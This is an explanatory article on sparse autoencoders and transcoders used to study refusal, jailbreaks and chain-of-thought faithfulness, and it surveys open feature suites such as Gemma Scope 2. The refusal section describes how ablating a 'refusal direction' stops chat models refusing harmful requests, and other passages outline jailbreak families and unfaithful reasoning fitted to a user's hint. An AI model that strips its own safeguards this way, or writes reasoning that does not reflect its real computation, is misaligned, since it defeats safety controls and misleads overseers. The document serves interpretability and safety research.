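# Sparse autoencoders and transcoders in the study of refusal, jailbreaks and chain-of-thought faithfulness

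## Sparse features, refusal, jailbreaks and faithful reasoning explained

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are small neural networks that researchers train on the internal activity of a large language model to describe that activity in terms a person can read. A language model handles text as long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely has a meaning of its own. The two tools re-express these lists as combinations of *features*, which some papers call "latents". Each feature is an entry in a large learned dictionary and has a direction in the model's internal space. It also has a strength on each word, which is usually zero.

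Safety researchers use features to study why a chat model refuses a request, why certain prompts get past its refusals, and whether the reasoning it writes before an answer reflects the computation that produced the answer. They cannot answer these questions from the output alone. A refusal reads the same whether the model represented the request as dangerous or only reacted to a suspicious word, and a well-argued explanation may have played no part in producing the conclusion.

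### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Almost all the models in this field are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and updates that vector through a series of layers. The vector at a given layer and token is called an *activation*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives its length as hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

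Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several "heads", which move information from one token's vector to another's. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the MLP's neurons. Both parts add their output to the vector and leave what was there in place. With normalisation steps left out, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as

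$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}),$$

where the sum runs over the attention heads. The running total is the *residual stream*. At any depth it equals the token's original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added, so a contribution made in layer 3 is still present in layer 20 unless some layer in between has cancelled it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

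Interpreting an activation one number at a time mostly fails. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect single coordinates to be meaningful, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate the surrounding matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically with entirely different coordinates. Neurons inside an MLP are more likely to be meaningful, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity.

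The leading explanation is *superposition*, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction, and the overlap causes little interference if few features are active at once. Each neuron's activity then mixes many features, because its axis overlaps with many of their directions.

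Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. In one experiment, they gave a network five input features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were active most of the time, the trained network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 along its neighbour's direction. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

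There is reason to expect a lot of superposition in the residual stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, a hundred times more neurons than dimensions have written to it. The effect of superposition on safety behaviour is less certain. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. A representation of harmful requests could plausibly be both rare and safety-critical. Some concepts also don't reduce to one direction. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points to recent findings of interpretable features with a more complicated geometry, although sparse methods can still pick out local structure in them.

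### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts to undo superposition. It takes an activation and rebuilds it from a small number of entries in a dictionary much larger than the activation itself. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical report on an open collection of such networks, give the standard form. For an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers,

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

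The first equation is the encoder. It produces a list $f(x)$ of $M$ strengths, one per feature, where $M$ is far larger than $n$. The second is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices, and so the dictionary, to minimise

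$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_0 .$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active feature. The *reconstruction error* is $x - \hat{x}$, the part of $x$ that the dictionary does not reconstruct.

The function $\sigma$ keeps strengths from going negative and sets most of them to zero. Early SAEs used the ReLU function, which zeroes negative numbers, and penalised the sum of the strengths instead of their count. A TopK SAE keeps the *K* largest strengths on each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets any strength below it to zero. Both methods make it easier to separate deciding which features are active from estimating how strong they are.

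This objective does not refer to meaning, so researchers label features afterwards, usually by inspecting the texts that activate each feature most strongly. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) relied on summaries that a language model had written from such texts. A label like "dangerous request" is therefore a hypothesis about what a direction represents, and the feature may also respond to things absent from its strongest examples.

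A small example shows a further difficulty. An activation has two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), and a dictionary has three features. A researcher has labelled (1, 0) "dangerous topic", (0, 1) "request for instructions" and (0.6, 0.8) "dangerous request". The example leaves out the constants and sets the penalty at 0.1 for each active feature.

| Active features and strengths | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
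|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dangerous request" at 1.0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "dangerous topic" at 0.6, "request for instructions" at 0.8 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "request for instructions" at 0.8 | (0, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| "dangerous topic" at 0.6 | (0.6, 0) | 0.64 | 0.1 | 0.74 |

Two of the descriptions are perfect, and the one with a single composite feature has the lower loss. The older penalty on the sum of strengths gives the same ranking, 0.1 against 0.14. But the loss depends only on the activation, not on what the model does with it next. Suppose that later layers use the first number to detect dangerous subjects and the second to detect requests for instructions, and never use the two as a unit. The two-feature description would then match the model's own computation, but training would still lead to the composite. A good reconstruction therefore shows that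 a dictionary can describe an activation, but not that the model computes with the dictionary's features.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes a model's state at one point in the network. Explaining how one state leads to another requires tracing features through the MLPs in between, which is hard because each SAE feature is typically a mixture of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. An experiment can measure the connection between two features on one input, but the connection may differ on another. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an experiment on one text in which a feature for Polish surnames helps activate a feature after the MLP. This doesn't show whether a feature for English surnames would have done the same, or whether there are texts on which the Polish feature is active and the later one is not.

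A *transcoder* replaces the MLP where an SAE would only describe its input or output. It has the same encoder and decoder, but it takes the MLP's input $x$ and learns to produce the MLP's output:

$$L = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}, \qquad \hat{y}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each transcoder feature then has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream. Because the stream is a running sum, the direct effect of one feature on a feature in a later layer at the same token reduces to a product:

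$$\text{contribution of } i \text{ to } j = z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j),$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of the earlier feature, $d_i$ its decoder vector and $e_j$ the later feature's encoder vector. The strength changes from text to text, but the factor in brackets is fixed once training ends. If it equals 0.3, an earlier feature at strength 2 contributes 0.6 on any text whatever. This is the main reason for preferring transcoders when the aim is to trace a computation. Connections that run through attention heads need one more step: researchers hold the attention patterns at the values they took on the prompt in question, after which these connections are linear as well. The resulting account covers what information moved between tokens but leaves out why the heads moved it.

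Transcoder features seem no harder to interpret than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random features from each tool without knowing which tool each came from, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's. The sample is small, but *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) later reported that transcoder features earned higher interpretability scores on average, though their reconstruction was sometimes worse.

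A *skip connection* addresses the weaker reconstruction. Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, and a transcoder without a skip connection has to spend features on it. A skip transcoder handles this part with one additional matrix:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{skip}}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x .$$

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that the extra matrix improved the fit to the MLP without lowering interpretability scores. But some of the computation then passes through a dense matrix that has no features to label.

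The *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) deals with features that several layers build up together. A separate transcoder for each layer would show such a feature many times over, as a chain of near copies. In a CLT, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it as

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'} ,$$

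so that the estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ sums contributions from features at that layer and all earlier ones. When they substituted their largest CLT for the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the altered model chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. To study a single prompt they therefore add the reconstruction errors back as constants, which makes the outputs agree exactly, and draw an *attribution graph*, a map of which features contributed to which others and to the output token.

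A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can match the original model's output exactly while computing it differently. The shortcuts that make a CLT's graphs compact can therefore mislead readers about how the original model works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a Boolean toy model that a CLT can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps that gives the same result.

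### Refusal and the refusal direction

After its initial training on text, a model continues whatever text it receives, including harmful requests. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to decline requests for harmful content. The resulting refusals use fairly similar wording and often begin with an apology or a statement of inability. Chat models also decline for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a request lacks essential information or is beyond the model's abilities.

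In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in activation space controls much of this behaviour, in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. The method is simple. Collect activations at a fixed layer and token position on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average each set, and subtract:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

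This difference of means is the *refusal direction*. To remove it from an activation, one subtracts the activation's component along it:

$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r} .$$

With the direction removed, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests; with the direction added, they refused harmless ones.

In a two-dimensional example, if harmful requests average (0.6, 0.8) and harmless ones (0.1, 0.8), the difference is (0.5, 0) and the unit direction is (1, 0). Projecting out this direction turns (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8), which is close to the harmless average but not equal to it. In a real model, the gap can matter. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the altered activation is not guaranteed to land at a meaningful location, and reports that an RWKV model produced nonsense after the procedure.

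Later studies have kept the finding but qualified it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of them. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions, forming cones in activation space, in which each direction could control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) distinguished a direction for harmfulness, read at the user's instruction, from a direction for refusal, read after it. On their evidence, a model can still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses the refusal.

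Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of eleven categories of refusal, from hate speech to incomplete questions. The directions differed markedly, with a cosine similarity between pairs of typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the models refused. Removing a direction was more selective. Without the safety-related direction, refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety categories.

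The refusal direction is therefore effective for controlling refusal but explains little about how it works. It is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, so it combines everything that distinguishes the two, including the subject matter, the recognition that a request is harmful and the tendency to decline. Sparse features can help separate these components. Yeo and colleagues distinguish *harm features*, which respond to harmful subject matter or requests, from *refusal features*, which directly promote declining.

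### Jailbreaks

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) sorts jailbreaks into two families. Wrapper attacks surround the unchanged request with other text, such as a fictional role for the model, a demand for a special output format or an algorithmically optimised string of characters. Rewriting attacks change the request itself by paraphrasing it, splitting it up or presenting it as part of a persuasive argument, and attackers often use a second language model for this.

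A wrapper leaves the harmful words in place, so a researcher can compare activations on the same tokens with and without the surrounding text and attribute any change to the context. A rewritten request has no matching tokens to compare. If a harm feature is weaker on it, the jailbreak may have interfered with the model's recognition of harm, or the new wording may contain less of what the feature responds to. Assogba and colleagues therefore chose their features using only wrapper attacks and kept rewriting attacks for testing.

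### Interventions and what they show about cause

A feature that is active whenever a model refuses may cause the refusal or merely accompany it. To find out which, researchers change the feature's activation while the model runs and observe the output. Changing activations to alter a model's behaviour is called *steering*.

*Ablation* sets a feature to zero. With an SAE, the researcher encodes the activation, zeroes the chosen feature's strength, decodes, and lets the model continue from the result. If the decoded vector replaces the original, as in the SAE ablations of Joad and colleagues, the model loses the reconstruction error along with the feature, and some of the measured effect may come from that loss. Assogba and colleagues add the error back after their edits, so that only the chosen features change.

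If refusals stop after an ablation, the feature was necessary for them on the prompts tested. If refusals continue, the result is less conclusive, because another part of the model may be producing them in the feature's place. The dictionary itself can also cause a null result. In the two-number example, the SAE represents the activation with "dangerous request" alone, so "dangerous topic" is already zero and ablating it changes nothing, even if the model relies on that direction.

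*Clamping* fixes a feature at a chosen value, often well above its normal range. If clamping a feature high makes a model refuse, the feature can produce refusals, but this does not show that it produces them in ordinary use, since a large enough push in many directions will disturb a model. As controls, Joad and colleagues compared their refusal features with random sets of features of the same size and with random directions.

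*Activation patching* uses values that the model itself produces. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, for example a harmful request and a harmless one that differ by a single word, and copies one activation, or the strength of one feature, from the harmless run into the harmful one. The resulting change in the output is the *indirect effect* of the patched component. Yeo and colleagues measure it as a shift in probability from the first word of a refusal to the first word of a compliant answer. Patching gives good evidence that a component carries the difference between the two prompts, but no information about what the prompts share, and the result may not hold for another pair.

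An SAE may have tens of thousands of features at each layer, and a separate run for every one of them is expensive. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once:

$$\text{effect of } i \approx (a_i^{\text{harmless}} - a_i^{\text{harmful}})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i},$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $m$ the measure of the output, and the derivative the one that holds on the harmful prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass suffice. The estimate assumes that the output responds in a straight line, which fails wherever a later feature switches on only above a threshold. Attribution patching can therefore nominate candidates, and an actual intervention has to confirm them. For refusal there is a second approximation: the measure looks at one token, while a refusal extends over many, and a model that begins with an apology may still go on to comply.

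### Faithfulness, correctness and plausibility

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Its *faithfulness* is the degree to which it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Faithfulness is independent of correctness (whether the answer is right) and plausibility (whether the reasoning would convince a reader).

A user gives a model a multiplication problem and remarks that the result is probably 391. The model writes several lines of plausible arithmetic and concludes with 391, which is correct. If the model took the number from the remark and fitted the arithmetic to it, its chain of thought is unfaithful, and the same process would have produced an equally plausible derivation of a wrong number if the user had suggested one. Conversely, a model that makes a mistake in its second line and carries it through to a wrong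 answer has reasoned incorrectly but reported its reasoning faithfully.

The literature on features also uses "faithful" in other senses. Dunefsky and colleagues call a transcoder faithful when its output is close to that of the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues say their substitute model has "mechanistic faithfulness" when it responds to perturbations as the original does. Yeo and colleagues call a set of features faithful to refusal if turning the features up or down changes how often the model refuses. These uses all concern whether a researcher's description matches the model, while chain-of-thought faithfulness concerns whether the model's own text does.

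Reading the text cannot establish that kind of faithfulness, because faithful and unfaithful processes would both produce plausible text. One can test the text from outside, by altering a written step and checking whether the answer changes, or look for the step among the model's features. The second approach has all the limits on features and interventions described above. An active feature for "carry the one" would show that the model represents the step, but only an intervention could show that the answer depends on it. Faithfulness will often be a matter of degree, since a model may compute some of its written steps as stated and fill in others after the answer is settled.

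## Open feature suites and their measured quality

A researcher who wants to study a model through sparse features needs a dictionary for that model, and making one takes a lot of computing power and storage. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used more than a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations for *Gemma Scope*, which covers three models of moderate size. Few groups have these resources, so most work on refusal and reasoning relies on a handful of published collections, or suites. The models, layers and training texts used for these suites limit what other researchers can study.

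### The main suites

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024. It has SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at three sites per layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. It has less of what a study of refusal would need. Gemma 2 27B has SAEs at only three layers, and only the 2B model has transcoders. Almost all the SAEs and transcoders are for base models, which were not trained to refuse. The exception is a set of SAEs for the 9B chat model, at three layers of the residual stream.

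*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, October 2024) added 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the model's 32 layers has sparse autoencoders at the same three sites, plus transcoders, all in two widths of about 32,000 and 128,000 features. The suite made it possible to trace features through every MLP of an 8B model, though this was again a base model.

SAEs trained on a base model can still be useful on its chat version. Lieberum and colleagues generated 1,024 replies with the 9B chat model and reconstructed its activations with SAEs trained on each model. The base SAEs disturbed the chat model's predictions almost as little as the chat SAEs did, although they reconstructed the activations noticeably less accurately. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly re-weights existing features and adds some new ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. The similar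 effect on predictions is less reassuring for refusal than for most topics, because a refusal feature may well be one of the new ones, and if it matters on only a few tokens, its absence would hardly change an average over ordinary replies.

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers newer models, with 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Two of these are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP components, and six of the seven are base models. The SAEs cover only the residual stream, at every layer. The team presents them as development tools and used their features to find redundant benchmark questions, classify toxic text, generate safety training data and stop a model from switching languages mid-answer. *Qwen-Scope* includes no transcoders, but Hanna and colleagues had published a separate set for Qwen-3 in 2025, with 163,840 features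 per layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used that set to find feature circuits.

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the chat versions of Qwen3. The SAEs cover three sites in every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models, and the residual stream in the first nine layers of the 8B model. Although these are chat models, the training text was educational web pages. The weights had not yet been released when the paper appeared in June 2026.

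Most of the licences allow wide reuse. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), a test of 13 open transcoders, lists Apache 2.0 for the Llama Scope transcoders and MIT for the Qwen-3 ones.

| Suite | Models | SAE sites | Base or chat | Transcoders | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (July 2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; 27B at three layers | Attention, MLP, residual stream; residual stream only for 27B | Base; 9B chat at three layers | 2B only | CC-BY-4.0 |
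| Llama Scope (October 2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | Attention, MLP, residual stream | Base | Every layer | Apache 2.0 (transcoders) |
| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Attention, MLP, residual stream | Both | Every layer; cross-layer for 270M and 1B | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Qwen-Scope (May 2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream | Base; chat for Qwen3.5-27B | None | Open weights |
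| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (June 2026) | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B; 8B in part | Attention, MLP, residual stream; residual stream only for 8B | Chat | None | Weights promised |

### Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope 2 is the only suite in the table that covers chat models, includes transcoders and spans every layer, so it is the natural choice for work on refusal. Google DeepMind published it on 19 December 2025, although it had already made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. McDougall and colleagues report training more than a trillion parameters in total and storing about 110 petabytes of data.

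Every layer of every model has SAEs at three sites, along with transcoders. A researcher can therefore trace a representation of harm from the layer where it appears to the layer where a refusal forms, without guessing the right layer in advance. The sets that cover every layer have about 16,000 or 256,000 features, with about 10 or 100 active per token. Four layers, located 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model, have more options, including residual-stream SAEs with up to a million features and 10, 50 or 150 active per token.

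Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the model card for one of the chat versions, recommends a width of 64,000 or 256,000 and a "medium" setting of 30 to 60 active features. McDougall and colleagues list dictionaries with the medium setting only at the four selected layers, so a study that spans the whole model has to use a sparser or denser setting.

A dictionary's width affects how broad a concept each feature covers. He, Shu and colleagues found a feature in the wide Llama Scope dictionary that was active only on Brexit, while the closest feature in the narrow dictionary covered historical movements in general. Similarly, a narrow dictionary might have one feature for harmful requests, while a wide one might have separate features for fraud, weapons and self-harm. Ablating one of the separate features would leave the others in place, and refusals might continue for that reason alone.

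Wide dictionaries also seem to be less reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders trained with different random seeds and found that the share of features with a close match in the other run fell from about 30% at a width of 32,000 to about 2% at a width of one million. Many of the unmatched features are rarely active, so the share of activations from matched features fell less steeply, from 30% to 14%. Gemma Scope 2 includes repeat runs with different seeds for one combination of width and sparsity at the four selected layers, so researchers who find a refusal feature there can check whether it appears in another run.

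#### Matryoshka training

The SAEs use a method called *Matryoshka training*, after the nested Russian dolls. An ordinary SAE has to reconstruct an activation with the whole dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE also has to do so with only the first part of it, for several sizes of that part:

$$L = \sum_{m \in \{m_1,\, m_2,\, \dots,\, M\}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2 + \text{sparsity penalty},$$

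where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. The early features have to work without the later ones, which encourages them to represent general concepts and leaves details to the rest.

The method addresses *feature absorption*. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for harmful requests and another for requests about fraud. Sparsity favours using only the fraud feature on fraud requests, because its direction can include the "harmful" part. The general feature then does not activate on fraud requests, and someone monitoring it would wrongly conclude that the model had not recognised them as harmful.

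In the announcement, McDougall and colleagues write that Matryoshka training resolves certain flaws discovered in the first Gemma Scope. The technical paper, however, lists as an open question whether the method resolves feature splitting. It does confirm that early features are active more often, as one would expect if they are more general.

#### Chat versions

For the first Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained their chat SAEs on ordinary documents wrapped in chat formatting. For the second, McDougall and colleagues had the Gemma 3 models answer user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, then fine-tuned the base-model SAEs on activations from these conversations. The fine-tuning data therefore covers the models' own replies, including any refusals.

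Starting from the base-model SAE also lets a researcher compare a feature with its earlier version to study what chat training changed. But the dictionary begins with concepts from the base model and may keep them where a new feature would describe the chat model better. The prompts are also mostly general conversation, and dictionaries tend to reflect their training text. For example, in a map of 16,384 Gemma Scope features, Google PAIR found many devoted to programming. Features specific to jailbreaks or long reasoning could therefore be scarce.

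#### Transcoders and multi-layer dictionaries

All five model sizes have transcoders at every layer, with and without a skip connection. In McDougall and colleagues' tests, the skip connection improved reconstruction, as in earlier work. It also made attribution graphs more compact, with fewer features accounting for the same share of the total influence on the output. The comparison they plot uses a single harmless prompt, the start of an acronym, on the 1B chat model.

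Each model also has *crosscoders*, which describe the activations at the four selected layers together. A crosscoder feature reads the activation at one of these layers and helps reconstruct the activations at that layer and the later ones. If a jailbreak leaves a harm representation intact in the middle of the model but not near the end, a crosscoder could show this with one feature, whereas with separate SAEs, researchers would have to match features between layers by hand. The crosscoder could not show which MLP or attention head had removed the representation, because it describes the activations at the selected layers but not the computation between them.

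Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) describe the computation, but only the 270M and 1B Gemma 3 models have them, probably because CLTs take so much compute to train. A CLT needs a separate decoder matrix for every pair of a reading layer and a writing layer at or above it, which makes $n(n+1)/2$ matrices for $n$ layers. That is 351 for the 26 layers of the 1B model and 1,953 for the 62 layers of the 27B model, where each matrix is also larger. McDougall and colleagues reduced the compute by starting from trained single-layer dictionaries and skipping features that duplicated ones already chosen from earlier layers. Even so, anyone who wants the compact graphs of a CLT has to use one of the two small models, which can produce only fairly simple reasoning. Questions about faithfulness are more interesting on the larger models, but there one has to trace the computation through per-layer transcoders.

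### How researchers measure quality

Three measures are in common use. The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) compares the reconstruction error with the error of a trivial method that always predicts the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}.$$

A dictionary's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0 if it reconstructs every activation perfectly and 1 if it does no better than always returning the average activation. Llama Scope instead divides the squared error by the squared length of the activation, without subtracting the average. For example, suppose a model has only two activations, (10, 1) and (10, −1), and a dictionary always returns (10, 0). The dictionary captures nothing that distinguishes the two, so its FVU is 1, but by the Llama Scope formula it explains 99% of the variance.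 Figures from different suites are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

The *added language-model loss* measures how much worse the model's predictions get when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. For one wide SAE at a middle layer, He, Shu and colleagues report an increase of 0.162 on the base model and 0.090 on the chat model. Assuming the usual natural-log units, the model's typical probability for the correct next token falls by about 15% and 9%, respectively. He, Shu and colleagues warn that the smaller figure does not mean the SAE suits the chat model better, since chat text may be easier to predict despite the disturbance.

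*Automated interpretability scores* test the labels given to features. In the version that McDougall and colleagues use, a language model reads texts that activate a feature and texts that don't, then writes an explanation of the feature. It then receives the explanation with a shuffled list of texts and picks out those it expects to activate the feature. A high score means that the explanation predicts when the feature is active, but it doesn't establish how the model uses the feature.

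In Gemma Scope 2, allowing more active features or a wider dictionary improves reconstruction without much effect on interpretability scores, which tend to be higher for features that are active less often. An extra penalty on frequently active features eliminated those active on more than 10% of tokens. Residual-stream SAEs increase loss more than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs, although their FVU is similar. Lieberum and colleagues found the same in 2024. Their explanation was that each MLP or attention output is a small part of the residual stream, so a large error in one does little damage, while an error in the stream itself affects everything that follows.

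Other suites show a different pattern. He, Shu and colleagues found that residual-stream SAEs generally had lower added loss and better reconstruction than SAEs at other sites. He, Wang and colleagues found that attention SAEs damaged Qwen3's predictions the most. These groups used different models and training texts, and they did not all read the attention output at the same point. There is no general answer to which site gives the most reliable dictionary, so researchers studying refusal need the figures for the particular SAE they use.

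The measures can also rank two methods differently on the same layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski built a simple alternative to the transcoder by keeping only the most active neurons of an MLP and correcting their output with one trained matrix. This alternative had a much higher FVU than the transcoders, but it changed the model's next-token probabilities less. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore has little influence on the output. At the usual sparsity, however, the Gemma Scope transcoders gave attribution graphs in which more of the influence came from features and less from reconstruction errors.

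Many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In the late layers of Gemma 3, such copies accounted for 58% of feature activations in the 1B model and 83% in the 27B model. A refusal feature from a late-layer transcoder may therefore just copy a neuron that a researcher could have inspected without a transcoder.

Interpretability scores based only on the texts that activate a feature most strongly can miss much of what the feature responds to. He, Shu and colleagues used only such texts when they judged about 10% of the Llama Scope features they examined to be uninterpretable. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that single neurons look about as coherent as transcoder features on these texts, but that the neurons' scores drop when weaker activations are included.

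For work on refusal, the most serious limitation is the test data. Unless they note otherwise, McDougall and colleagues evaluated on the kind of text Gemma 3 saw in pretraining, and the results are averages over all tokens. A dictionary could therefore score well while missing a model's entire refusal mechanism. For example, if a dictionary lacks a feature that matters on one token in 10,000, and the loss on that token rises by 5, which is enormous, the average rises by only 0.0005, a tiny fraction of the increases He, Shu and colleagues report.

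One way to make dictionaries more relevant to behaviour is to include behaviour in the training objective. For a few Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues added a short fine-tuning phase with the loss

$$L = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha \approx \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}}.$$

MSE is the reconstruction error, and KL measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The factor $\alpha$ brings the two terms to the same scale, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL term. The KL term pushes the dictionary to keep whatever affects the output, but it does not favor separate features over a composite one when both reconstruct the activation exactly.

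Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there is no consensus on what makes a reliable metric for an SAE or its features, and McDougall and colleagues later said the same.

### Neuronpedia and the safety demonstration

Most people use these suites through Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features. Each feature has a page showing its automatic labels and the features most similar to it. The site's page for the largest Gemma 3 chat model, *gemma-3-27b-it*, also links to tools for steering the model and for circuit tracing, which draws attribution graphs for a prompt. Users can take a first look with these tools without needing the weights or a large computer. In early 2026, Neuronpedia reported that the Gemma Scope 2 weights were final but that it was still uploading feature pages and labels.

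McDougall and colleagues used the site to build a demonstration of safety-relevant features in the chat version of Gemma 3 27B. Visitors can check that the dictionary contains such features and see which texts activate them. This is a good way to find candidates for an experiment. But because the features were hand-picked, the demonstration doesn't show how many similar-looking features would fail a test, or how often the chosen ones don't activate when they should.

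A picture in the announcement shows a feature labelled "Online scams and fraudulent emails", with phrases such as "Nigerian Prince" and "defrauding" highlighted according to how strongly the feature activates on them. According to the caption, this shows how the model determines that an email may be fraudulent. But the highlighting shows only where the feature is active, not whether the model's verdict depends on it.

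Labels need similar caution. For one feature halfway through the 27B chat model, Neuronpedia lists two automatic explanations, written by different language models. One is "harmful content", and the other describes refusal messages about sexual exploitation or violence that cite guidelines and offer sources of help. If a jailbreak lowered the feature's activity, a researcher who took it for a harm feature would conclude that the model had failed to register the harm, while one who took it for a refusal feature would conclude that the model may have registered the harm but not gone on to refuse. Both explanations could be partly right, since harmful subject matter and refusals usually appear in the same conversations.

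### Announced uses and open problems

In the announcement, McDougall and colleagues write that the chat tools "enable analysis" of jailbreaks, refusal mechanisms and chain-of-thought faithfulness. Google DeepMind's product page *Gemma Scope* makes the stronger claim that researchers can use transcoders for "verifying faithfulness to chain-of-thought reasoning".

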